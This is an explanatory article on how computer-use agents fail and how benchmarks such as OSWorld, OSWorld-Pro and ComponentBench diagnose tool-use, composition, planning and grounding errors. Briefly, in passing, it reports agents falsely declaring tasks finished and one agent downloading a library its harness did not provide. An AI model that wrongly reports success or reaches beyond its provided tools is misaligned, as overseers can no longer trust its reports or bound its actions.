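# Tool use, compositional generalisation and long-horizon planning as distinct failures of computer-use agents

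## What computer-use agents do and how they are scored

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks on a computer. It looks at the screen or a program's output, takes an action such as a click or a command, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Three common explanations for a failed attempt are that the agent used a tool wrongly, that it could not combine skills it has separately, and that it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

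In one task of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office jobs from the research group XLANG Lab, the agent files a travel expense claim through an old web portal. It has to get the account codes and the list of files to attach from a guideline, the receipts and e-tickets from an email inbox, the charges from a bank's website, and the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email can arrive while the agent works and change what the claim should contain.

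Suppose the agent fetches the bank charges by calling a function that takes two dates, and it passes the wrong month. The function runs normally, but the claim ends up with the wrong amount. This is a failure of tool use. Another agent might reliably read receipts, search bank records and fill in web forms as separate tasks, but still enter the receipt's total where the guideline requires the sum that left the account. It has the skills but fails at combining them in a new way, which researchers call a failure of compositional generalisation. A third agent fails at long-horizon planning when it reads at step 10 that each hotel night needs its own receipt, but two hundred steps later attaches one file for the whole stay.

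Something close to the last case did happen. Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence during the expense task, but by the time it submitted the claim, the daily allowances and the attachments were no longer exactly right. People tend to call this a failure of long-horizon planning, where "horizon" means the length of a task, measured in agent steps or in the time a skilled person needs. The label is imprecise because an agent can choose sensible subgoals in a sensible order and still forget a rule. Its weakness is then in keeping track of the task state, meaning the constraints, the facts found so far, the items done and the items left.

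### The loop, and three ways to act

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that *OSWorld 2.0* extends, describes a computer task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer's state *s* is everything true of it, including files that are not open and windows behind other windows. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, typically the instruction and a screenshot. The process is called partially observable because a screenshot shows only a small part of the state. The agent then produces an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, for example a click at pixel (300, 540), which moves the computer to a new state, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a limit on steps.

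*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *h<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*, *g*, *c*), a rule that gives the next action based on what the agent has kept from earlier steps (*h*), what it sees now (*o*), the user's goal (*g*) and the constraints on it (*c*). This notation helps locate errors, since an agent can misread *o*, lose part of *h*, or have both right and still produce a badly formed action.

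How much of *h* remains depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that supplies observations, tools, memory and step limits. In the 2024 experiments, the harness gave the model only the three most recent observations and actions. A rule the agent had read in a document could therefore drop out of its input a few steps later, however good the model was.

Agents act in three ways. The most general is screen control, which works on nearly anything a person can operate. The agent moves the mouse, clicks, drags and types in the graphical interface, usually guided by screenshots. The second is the command line, where the agent types commands or runs scripts, and one line can rename a thousand files. The third is the tool call, a structured request to a program that names a function and its arguments. An agent can send tool calls to an application's own programming interface (API)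 or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* that evaluations long neglected tool calls. They built a version of OSWorld that measures tool calls alongside screen control.

Chen and colleagues note that low-level actions depend on exact positions and stable timing, so a small coordinate error causes a misclick. A command or API call combines many small steps into one, which saves effort and leaves a clearer log, but a single mistake can do more damage.

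In practice agents mix the three, and benchmarks do not always prevent this. OSWorld accepts actions as Python code. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the benchmark task by task and found that about 15% of its tasks need only a terminal. In another 30% or so, scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. It also saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a spreadsheet library that its harness had not provided, to fill in a table with code. A high OSWorld score is therefore weaker evidence of skill with a mouse than it appears.

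### Grounding, the cause to rule out first

Grounding is finding the right element on the screen and acting on it accurately. Grounding errors are a fourth source of failure and can look like any of the other three. If the agent types the correct amount into the box next to the intended one, the finished claim looks as though the agent misread or forgot the guideline.

In 2024 grounding was the dominant problem. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by agents running on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often wrote correct, detailed steps in their code comments and then clicked in the wrong place. The first miss led some agents to click repeatedly until they ran out of steps, and others to open a pop-up or an unrelated program by accident and get stuck there. Someone who read only the last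 twenty steps of such a run would probably diagnose bad planning. Claude 3, a competitor at the time, proposed good high-level solutions but then mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C.

Moving windows, shrinking them or cluttering the desktop with irrelevant programs cut an agent's performance by 60% to 80% on 28 tasks where it had succeeded about half the time. The tasks still needed the same skills and the same plan.

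Misclicks explain far fewer failures in 2026 than they used to. The trajectory analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* found that current agents carry out local actions well and fail for other reasons. However, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists click mistakes among the failure modes of recent models. Anyone diagnosing a failed run on a graphical interface therefore still needs to check that the clicks hit their targets before blaming tool use, composition or planning.

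### OSWorld, from 12% to past the human baseline

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in ordinary programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice suite, the email client Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP. In a typical task, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. About a quarter (101) span several applications. Thirty are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so. Evaluators may leave out the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site, so many results cover only 361.

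OSWorld's tasks are short, taking a person a median of 111.94 seconds. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents take about 30 steps on average, but far fewer are necessary. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues in which the median task needs only six clicks, text entries or key commands, and only about 12% of tasks need more than twenty. OSWorld therefore provides little evidence about whether agents lose track of a task over a long horizon.

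When the benchmark appeared in April 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks. It ran on GPT-4 and read the accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on the screen with their names and positions. No agent working from screenshots alone completed more than 5.8%. Computer science students with basic software skills, who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before, completed 72.36%.

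In July 2025 the makers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten spent some two months on roughly 300 reported problems, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and overly strict scoring scripts. They mostly changed the scripts rather than the tasks. The best agent at the time scored about 61%.

Agents have since passed the human figure by a wide margin. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using only screen control. The top entry, at 90.2%, is Intelligence-Indeed Agent, an "agentic framework", meaning a fixed workflow around one or more models. It can also run code. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* page, which also collects results from developers, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1% in October 2026.

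These agents have outscored a group of students who were using unfamiliar software on tasks of about two minutes, some of which were faulty at the time. XLANG Lab kept the original study's 72% estimate of human performance when it launched the repaired version of the benchmark. Agents may also have little room left to improve their scores, because Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. However, Epoch AI wrote this when the best scores were near 70%, and the makers have kept editing the benchmark since then.

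### How a run becomes a score

A verifier is the program or judge that checks from the final result whether the agent did the task. OSWorld uses 134 checking functions. For a given task, after the agent stops, one piece of code fetches the relevant evidence from the machine, such as the saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and another compares it with what the task requires. The steps the agent took do not affect its score. This is sensible because most office tasks can be done in many ways, but it also lets an agent pass if it reached the right state by luck.

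Verifiers can accept bad results or reject good ones. One OSWorld task asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and Epoch AI found that its verifier accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10%. The second kind of error is better documented. For example, an instruction to double-space two paragraphs doesn't specify how to treat the blank line between them, but the original verifier accepted only one treatment.

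In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), mostly because the verifier rejected a successful result and otherwise because the task was broken. The error rate was 17.5% for the 57 OSWorld runs, which came from the repaired version. One of those OSWorld tasks required information about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how often benchmarks wrongly pass a run.

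The step budget, the maximum number of actions an agent may take, also moves scores. Yutori's copy of the official results lists several models at three budgets, mostly from single runs:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.1% |

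Many of Sonnet 4.5's failures at 15 steps were unfinished runs. UI-TARS, a model trained specifically for computer use, gained almost nothing from a higher step limit, so its failures had another cause. Scores also depend on the harness. According to Steel.dev, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official results and 78.5% on Anthropic's own revised harness, with 100 steps in both cases.

Pass or fail is too coarse a measure for longer tasks, so benchmark makers break the result into many checks. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes. Partial score is the average share of checks passed per task. An agent that gets 26 of 27 equally weighted checks right on the expense claim earns a partial score of 96% but no credit for strict completion. On *OSWorld 2.0*, which has about 27 checks per task, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6% strict completion and a partial score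 of 54.8%. Steel.dev lists the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9%, but on modified tasks and grading. Strict completion is closer to what an employer cares about, since a claim with one wrong field gets sent back. Partial score is more useful for comparing two agents that both fail.

Neither measure identifies the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues locate where in the run the agent failed by using tasks made of subgoals, 9.2 on average, that must be completed in order. Agents stuck at the first and ninth subgoals therefore no longer both score zero. Dong and colleagues investigate why the agent failed by reading the whole run and labelling the earliest error that caused it to fail. Among the 122 failures they judged genuine, faulty planning and failure to check results outnumbered execution errors, which include misclicks, invalid tool arguments and lost context in their classification.

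A success rate alone can easily mislead readers about why an agent fails. In the original OSWorld results, GPT-4V succeeded on 13.74% of tasks within one application and 6.57% of tasks that spanned several, while people did about equally well on both. The gap could reflect a failure to combine skills, but it could also reflect misclicks, which these agents made frequently, because tasks across several applications tend to take more actions. If each click lands with probability 0.9, independently of the others, an agent completes a six-click task 53% of the time and a twelve-click task 28% of the time, so success roughly halves without any failure of composition. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a controlled comparison that keeps the number of clicks fixed and changes only the combination of skills.

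## How an evaluation isolates one cause of failure

A failed run on its own rarely reveals its cause. Researchers look for it by comparing runs that differ in one respect, replacing part of the agent with something that cannot fail, testing small pieces of a task separately, or reading the record of the run and marking where it went wrong.

### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

An evaluation isolates one cause of failure most cleanly by running the same task twice with a single difference. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, using 519 pairs of tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Within each pair, the instruction and the success condition stayed the same, and only the website changed. It might respond slowly, contain a decoy record, or display "Saved" without saving anything. A competent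 user could notice each change and work around it.

When the tasks were altered, the pass rates of six agents fell by 22.9 percentage points on average. People who tried 140 of the tasks lost 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task, so the altered tasks were still possible. The researchers grouped the changes by the ability an agent mainly needs in order to recover from them. Depending on the agent, pass rates fell by 25 to 39 points when it had to check that an action had worked, and by 8 to 19 points when it had to track which steps were done. Each run allowed at most 40 actions, so the smaller drop for tracking is weak evidence about tasks of several hundred steps.

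Two runs can also differ by chance. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so the outcome varied on roughly four tasks in ten although the task and the model stayed the same. Yin and colleagues also report that agents failed on 49.4% of the tasks they had solved on the unmodified website, but they would have failed some of those tasks on a second unmodified run too. The 22.9-point average drop is a more reliable measure of the modifications' effect, because chance affects both conditions alike.

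Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues handle the noise by running each task three times per condition. They call a task reliable if the agent solves it in all three runs, and they subtract the number of tasks that stop being reliable from the number that become reliable. McNemar's test then gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. When they rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out the success criteria, GPT-5's agent gained 48 more reliable tasks than it lost, and its average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Vague instructions therefore cause failures that someone reading the runs could easily mistake for planning failures. However, the researchers took the criteria from the scoring scripts, so the rewritten instructions also revealed which of several reasonable results the verifier would accept.

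### A baseline for combined skills

Suppose an agent has to find receipts in an inbox, total them in a spreadsheet and enter the total in a web form. Tested separately, it succeeds at these skills 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expected success rate for the whole task is the product:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787

If the agent completes the combined task only 55% of the time, the ratio of observed to expected success is 0.55 / 0.787, or 0.70.

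Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, make the same calculation for a workflow with five critical interactions, each 80% reliable, and get a maximum success rate of about 33%. CompWoB, a benchmark that joins simple web tasks into longer ones, allows this kind of comparison with real agents.

Dependence between errors cannot explain a shortfall as large as the one in the example. In the worst case, no two errors occur in the same run, so the failure rates add up to 5 + 10 + 8 = 23% and the success rate is 77%. In the best case, the errors overlap as much as possible, and the success rate equals that of the weakest skill, 90%. So if each skill is as reliable in the combined task as it was alone, and the task requires nothing else, the success rate must lie between 77% and 90%. A rate of 55% means that some skill became less reliable, that the combined task includes work the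 separate tests left out, or, if the trial was small, that the result may be due to chance. With 20 runs, an observed 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%, and the three skill estimates are also uncertain.

As with OSWorld's tasks across several applications, extra length could produce the shortfall without any failure to combine skills. Suppose each separate test takes ten steps and starts with the right program open. The combined task has those thirty steps plus fifteen more for switching programs and carrying data across. If each of the fifteen succeeds 97.6% of the time, the chance of completing them all is about 0.70, which accounts for the whole gap. Even without extra steps, the agent may become less reliable as the record of earlier steps grows. Over thirty steps, a fall in per-step success from 99.2% to 98.0% has the same effect.

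The control is a task with the same skills, number of steps and number of program switches, but in a combination the agent already knows. For example, the agent may have practised copying a receipt total into a form, while in the new task a spending limit on the form determines which receipts to total. If the agent succeeds on the familiar 45-step task about 79% of the time, as expected, the new combination explains the shortfall on the new task. If it succeeds 55% of the time, as it does on the new task, length and program switching are enough to explain the shortfall. At 65%, both contribute. Length and program switching reduce success to 0.83 of the expected rate, and the new combination reduces it to 0.85 of that, which leaves 0.70 of the expected rate.

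This control is weak when testers don't know which combinations are familiar to the agent. Someone testing a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data, so they can only guess which combinations the data includes. Researchers who train their own agent can choose those combinations.

### A design with three switches

The same reasoning applies to an experiment that varies three factors: the interface (screen control or tool calls), the combination of skills (familiar or new) and the task's length (short or long). This gives eight versions of a task, ideally with the same kind of result and the same verifier.

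| Comparison | Held fixed | What a drop identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and screen control | Combination and length | Errors in operating one interface, such as misclicks or wrong arguments |
| Familiar and new combination | Interface and length | A failure of compositional generalisation |
| Short and long task | Interface and combination | Accumulated slips, poor planning or lost task state |
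| Effect of a new combination in short tasks and in long ones | Interface | Whether length makes new combinations harder |

The last comparison helps show whether the failures are separate. If novelty and length reduce success independently, their ratios should multiply. An agent that keeps 85% of its successes when the combination is new, and 83% when the task is long, should keep about 70% when both are true. A result well below that would suggest a shared mechanism.

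Several benchmarks already vary the interface while keeping the task the same. Guan and colleagues gave agents the same web tasks but varied how they saw and acted on the page. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of tasks when it received a screenshot with the accessibility tree and could name the element it wanted, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to give coordinates. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched goals, starting states and verifiers across screen and command-line agents. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tests agents on successive releases of desktop programs such as Blender and QGIS, using a script that checks the saved file whichever release the agent used.

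Length is harder to change without changing something else. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce HORIZON, a benchmark that measures a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Counting the actions an agent actually takes would be misleading, because an agent can repeat a failed click fifty times on a short task. They lengthen tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining independent tasks into one. Joining tasks also requires the agent to switch between the parts and check that one has not disturbed another, so it changes length and combination together, which is the same problem as in the receipts example.

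Task length can also be measured by how long a person takes to do the task. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but human time only partly predicted their success, because some tasks also demand more perception and interaction from the agent.

### Replacing one part of the agent

Even when an evaluation shows that task length itself lowers success, it may not show whether the agent planned badly, executed a good plan badly or lost track of the task state. Researchers can replace one part of the agent with a perfect substitute, such as a correct plan, and measure how much success improves. The gain is the share of runs in which that part was the only obstacle. If a run has a bad plan and a misclick, each enough to cause failure, fixing only one will not make the run succeed, so the gains from different substitutes need not add up to the total failure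 rate.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) reports an early test in which an oracle gave the agent perfect click targets. The agent, based on GPT-4V, completed 50% of tasks on live websites, so half the tasks failed for reasons other than locating elements. The best real method for locating elements (grounding) fell 20 to 25% short of the oracle result. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) improved grounding while holding the planner fixed, then did the reverse. Success rose almost in proportion to grounding accuracy, while better planning helped less once the agent could locate elements well. Both papers tested older agents, whose clicks missed far more often than those of current agents.

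Giving an agent a plan can test whether poor planning caused its failure, but it is hard to provide a plan without also providing other help. In *Instruction Agent* (2025), people recorded themselves doing 20 OSWorld tasks that several leading agents had all failed, and software turned the recordings into written steps. An agent following these steps completed 60% of the tasks. But the steps came from recorded clicks and keystrokes, so they gave the agent knowledge of the interface as well as a plan. And because the tasks were chosen on the basis that other agents had failed them, agents might have completed some of them on a second attempt without any instructions.

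Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, isolate the plan more carefully, though for coding agents that repair software from the command line. They keep the model doing the repair, the harness and the 100-turn limit for the repair constant. The model works without a plan, writes its own plan of up to eight steps, or receives one from a stronger model. In a preliminary check, writing its own plan raised one model's success from 46.0% to 48.4% and another's from 50.8% to 52.8%. In the main experiment, the gains from changing the source of the plan were larger than the losses from moving models between harnesses. A plan from a stronger model is still an imperfect substitute, and it may contain the diagnosis of the bug, in which case the stronger model has done part of the repair as well as the planning.

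An evaluator can separate tool-use failures further by supplying part or all of a call. In the expense claim, the evaluator could name the right bank function and let the agent fill in the dates. If the agent still asks for the wrong month, choosing the function was not the problem. If the evaluator supplies the complete call and the claim still goes wrong, the cause lies in when the agent makes the call or what it does with the result.

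An evaluation can also score a plan without executing it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) does this on the grounds that an agent that plans well but often fails its tasks probably has an execution problem.

Many papers remove one part of the agent instead of perfecting it. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), removing the planning module, which guards against declaring a task finished too early, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's OSWorld score from 71.67% to 68.81%. Removing the module that breaks repetitive loops lowered the score by only 0.04 points. These figures measure what the modules add to this agent. The small drop could mean that loops are rare, that the model escapes them without help, or that the module doesn't work.

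### Testing single interface components

The product baseline requires success rates for skills tested alone, and ComponentBench measures these for the parts of a web page. Its 2,910 tasks cover 97 types of component, such as date pickers, sliders and filterable tables. In one task, a page shows three similar small tables, and the agent has to filter only the invoices table to late payments in euros and then press that table's "Apply" button. A program checks that the agent has applied the right filters and left the other tables unchanged. People need an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task, so planning and memory are unlikely to cause many failures.

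The best result was 95.2%, from Gemini 3 Flash with a tool that gives it the page's underlying structure. The same model passed 85.4% from screenshots alone. But agents passed fewer than 60% of the tasks on nine types of component that take people two steps at most. They resized table columns successfully only 24.4% of the time and set a range slider correctly 39.9% of the time. With sliders, agents usually find the right control but can't work out how far to drag it. In editable tables, they find the right row but don't know how to switch the cell into editing mode, so they fail from not knowing the interface rather than from a grounding error.

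The results also show why it is risky to vary only one factor and generalise. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 scored 86.1% from screenshots alone and 81.6% with the accessibility tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it scored 72.6% from screenshots alone and 82.3% with the tree. An evaluator who had tested only uncluttered pages would have wrongly concluded that the model generally does better from screenshots alone.

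Guan and colleagues have not yet tested how well component scores predict success in long workflows. The models in their main comparison are no longer the newest. However, they also tried Claude Opus 4.6 on a harder set of 912 tasks, and it still failed more than a third of them when given only screenshots.

### Scoring subgoals along the way

OSWorld-Pro applies a similar idea within long tasks. Wang and colleagues divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and collected 67,264 human annotations, which took more than 5,000 hours. For every step of a recorded run, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then judged new runs in the same way. Its judgments of whether a subgoal was completed matched the human labels in 94.1% of cases, close to the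 95.6% that independent human reviewers reached.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld. This gap doesn't identify a cause, because OSWorld-Pro changes several things at once. Its tasks use 3.45 applications on average instead of 1.34, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. The breakdown within the runs is more informative:

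| Model | Tasks completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves that made progress | Steps spent per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 17.8 |
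| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 80.7 |

MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, often missed basic targets such as the button that closes a window, so it still has a grounding problem that stronger models have mostly overcome. Sonnet 5 completed about as many tasks as Opus 5, but it was much worse at dragging and used four times as many steps on impossible subgoals. Opus 5's weakness was taking irrelevant actions, which used up 59 steps in one run where it completed every subgoal.

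The first two columns also show how far failed runs got. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each failed about a quarter of the tasks, but Opus 5 missed 14.4% of all feasible subgoals and GPT-5.6-Sol missed 6.9%. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, Opus 5 missed about 59% of the subgoals in a typical failed task and GPT-5.6-Sol about 27%.

The same figures show why the product baseline shouldn't use subgoal success rates. If the subgoals, about nine per task, were independent, GPT-5.6-Sol's 93.1% success rate on them would predict that it completes 52% of tasks, but it completed 74.8%. Its missed subgoals cluster in a minority of runs, as expected when each subgoal depends on the ones before it. Failing to reach a subgoal is not evidence that the agent lacks the skill for it, so some evaluators use labels such as Handled, Blocked and Untested.

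Subgoal scoring shows where an agent failed but not why. An agent that fails at subgoal seven may have done so because it misread a document at subgoal two. The judge matched people well on completion but less well on two other questions. On whether a step made progress, its agreement score was 74.7, compared with 94.1 for human reviewers. On whether a subgoal was possible, it scored 61.9, compared with their 91.6. The percentages for clicks and drags rely on those two judgements, so small differences between models in these columns mean little.

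### Labelling failed runs by cause

Someone still has to read the runs to find out why they failed. Dong and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures and first set aside the 15.3% of verdicts that were wrong, which comprised 16 successes marked as failures and 7 broken tasks. They found no such errors in 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks records in business software. In WebArena, where some checks match the text of the agent's answer, the verifier had rejected 5 good results out of 23. Another five of the 150 runs remained unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

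For these they used a taxonomy with three tiers:

| Tier | Categories, with number of runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification | Replanning in circles (20), violating the instructions (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | Wrong location or control (9), invalid tool arguments or unavailable action (6), losing earlier context (2) | 13.9% |
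| Verification and feedback | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8), missing or wrong check (4) | 39.3% |

The other 14 runs fit no tier or could have fit more than one. In a typical case from the largest category, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

These shares are poor evidence about the relative importance of tool use, composition and long-horizon planning. The taxonomy has no category for failing to combine known skills, so any such failure must be counted in another category, perhaps as a violated instruction. Lost context accounts for only two runs, but OSWorld's tasks are too short to reveal many failures of long-term memory.

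### When errors cascade

Labels like these usually name one primary cause, which works badly when one error leads to another. Suppose the agent clicks the wrong arrow on the bank's calendar, the site shows the previous month, and the agent copies that month's total into the claim and submits it without checking. Under Dong and colleagues' earliest-error rule, this is a grounding failure. A reader who looks for the last chance to prevent the failure would call it a missed check. Both labels are right in that correcting either error would have produced a correct claim. The share of failures attributed to grounding therefore depends partly on the labelling rule.

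Repeated actions are especially hard to classify. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure if the agent couldn't generate an alternative, and as a feedback failure if it had a workable plan but didn't detect that its actions were having no effect. Both failures can produce identical actions on the screen. Guan and colleagues found that 55.8% of failed runs in ComponentBench ended in a loop, and that loops were common in every category of failure. They regard looping as a symptom of being stuck, whatever the cause.

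The harness can also change the failure label. *CANDID* (2026) describes tests of two smaller models on OSWorld with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. With more steps, or a longer history of past screenshots, fewer runs ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring success. Yin and colleagues found that the type of failure also depended on the interface. When agents read the altered websites as text, in 75% of their failures they declared the task finished although a required change was missing. When agents saw only screenshots, 57% of failures were of another kind, such as repeating an action without progress.

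One response is to allow several labels per run. The seven categories in HORIZON overlap deliberately, so a run in which a forgotten constraint led to a planning error can receive both labels. *Agent Planning Benchmark* also allows several error labels per sample. Multiple labels record more of what happened, but the categories' shares no longer add up to 100%, and the labels still depend on judgement.

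Agreement between annotators indicates how much judgement the labels require. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In OSWorld-Pro, two people labelling the same steps reached values from 0.85 to 0.99 on narrow questions, such as whether a step completed a subgoal. In Dong and colleagues' audit, the two language models reached 0.71 on whether a verdict was right but only 0.41 on why the agent had failed. The two human groups reached 0.59 on their 104 runs, which were chosen to be difficult. For HORIZON, kappa was 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between people and the language model that labels the runs, but these figures come from only 40 runs.

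The evidence given to annotators also matters. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one model changed its verdict on 12 of the 150 runs and the other on 13. Guan and colleagues labelled failures in two ways, with fixed rules and with a language model. The share attributed to choosing the wrong target was 11.2% under the rules and 31.6% under the language model. The two methods covered different sets of agents and used different categories, so the gap overstates the disagreement, but neither number is safe to quote alone.

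A stricter way to test a diagnosis is to act on it. In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) grouped the screens of three Android apps and three websites by their function in a task, and found that a fifth of these groups accounted for 60.4% of the agents' errors. They then gave eight agents extra guidance only at those trouble spots. The share of correct steps rose by 2.8 percentage points on average, whereas the same kind of guidance on every screen lowered it by 3.2, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. The gain shrank to 1.88 points across seven agents on runs that had not been used to find the trouble spots. They scored individual steps rather than finished tasks, so the results don't show how many failed runs the guidance would have saved.

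## Selecting, filling in and ordering tool calls

An agent that works only through structured requests can't misclick, so grounding errors can't occur in tests without a screen. Tool use can still fail at seven stages: finding candidate tools, selecting one, filling in its arguments, calling it at the right point, reading the result, recovering from an error, and recognising that no tool applies.

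### Seven places for a call to fail

The table shows an invented failure at each stage of the travel expense claim. The trip took place in March, and amounts on the form must be in euros.

| Stage | Sample call | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | `search_tools("receipts")` | The e-ticket tool's description says "travel documents", so the search misses it |
| Selecting | `get_pending_charges(month="2026-03")` | The claim needs charges that have left the account, which a similar tool lists |
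| Filling in | `get_posted_charges(month="2026-02")` | Wrong month |
| Ordering | `submit_claim(id="C118")` | The agent has not yet attached the receipts |
| Reading | `set_amount(id="C118", eur=412.50)` | The bank's reply gave 412.50 in dollars and 381.20 in euros |
| Recovering | `attach(id="C118", file="hotel.heic")`, five times | The portal rejects this image format, and the agent never converts the file |
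| No tool applies | `get_posted_charges(month="2026-03")` | The agent is looking for a taxi fare paid in cash, so it should ask the employee |

Only the rejected image produces an error message. The software accepts the other six calls, so nothing warns the agent that it has made a mistake.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a database for the column `revenue` when the column is named `Revenue_USD`. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, calling a tool too early. A shop's rules allowed only one exchange per order, so the agent had to list every item to be exchanged before calling `exchange_delivered_order_items`. It exchanged the first item straight away and could then no longer exchange the second.

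It can be hard to tell which stage failed. If an agent searches Wikipedia for a figure that only the company's database contains, it may have found both tools and chosen the wrong one, or it may never have found the database tool. Many benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by putting every tool's description in the prompt, but then they don't test whether the agent can find tools. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which the agent can't call a tool until its search has returned it.

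### Tests of single calls and short chains

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) focuses on selecting a function and filling in its arguments in the required format, according to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026). *TinyLLM* (2025) lists BFCL's main task types: single calls, several calls at once, requests where the model should make no call, and multi-turn conversations.

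BFCL can score a call without running it. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that a parser turns the call into a syntax tree and compares its structure with the expected one. The order of the arguments doesn't affect the score, but a call fails if it gives text where the function needs a number. The method is fast and repeatable, but it can't show whether the model would have interpreted the result correctly or recovered from an error.

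BFCL tests the last of the seven stages with requests that none of the available functions can serve. In another benchmark, When2Call, the model can call a tool, not call one, or ask the user a question. Being able to ask matters in the taxi example, where doing nothing would be almost as bad as making a useless call.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) added tools that change the state of a simulated system, so one call can depend on another that the user's request doesn't mention. For example, sending a text message might fail until the agent calls another tool to switch on mobile service. A language model plays the user, and the scoring checks intermediate milestones as well as the end result. The strongest models in 2024 struggled with these dependencies, with converting everyday expressions into the form a tool requires (such as "tomorrow" into a date), and with requests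 that lacked necessary information.

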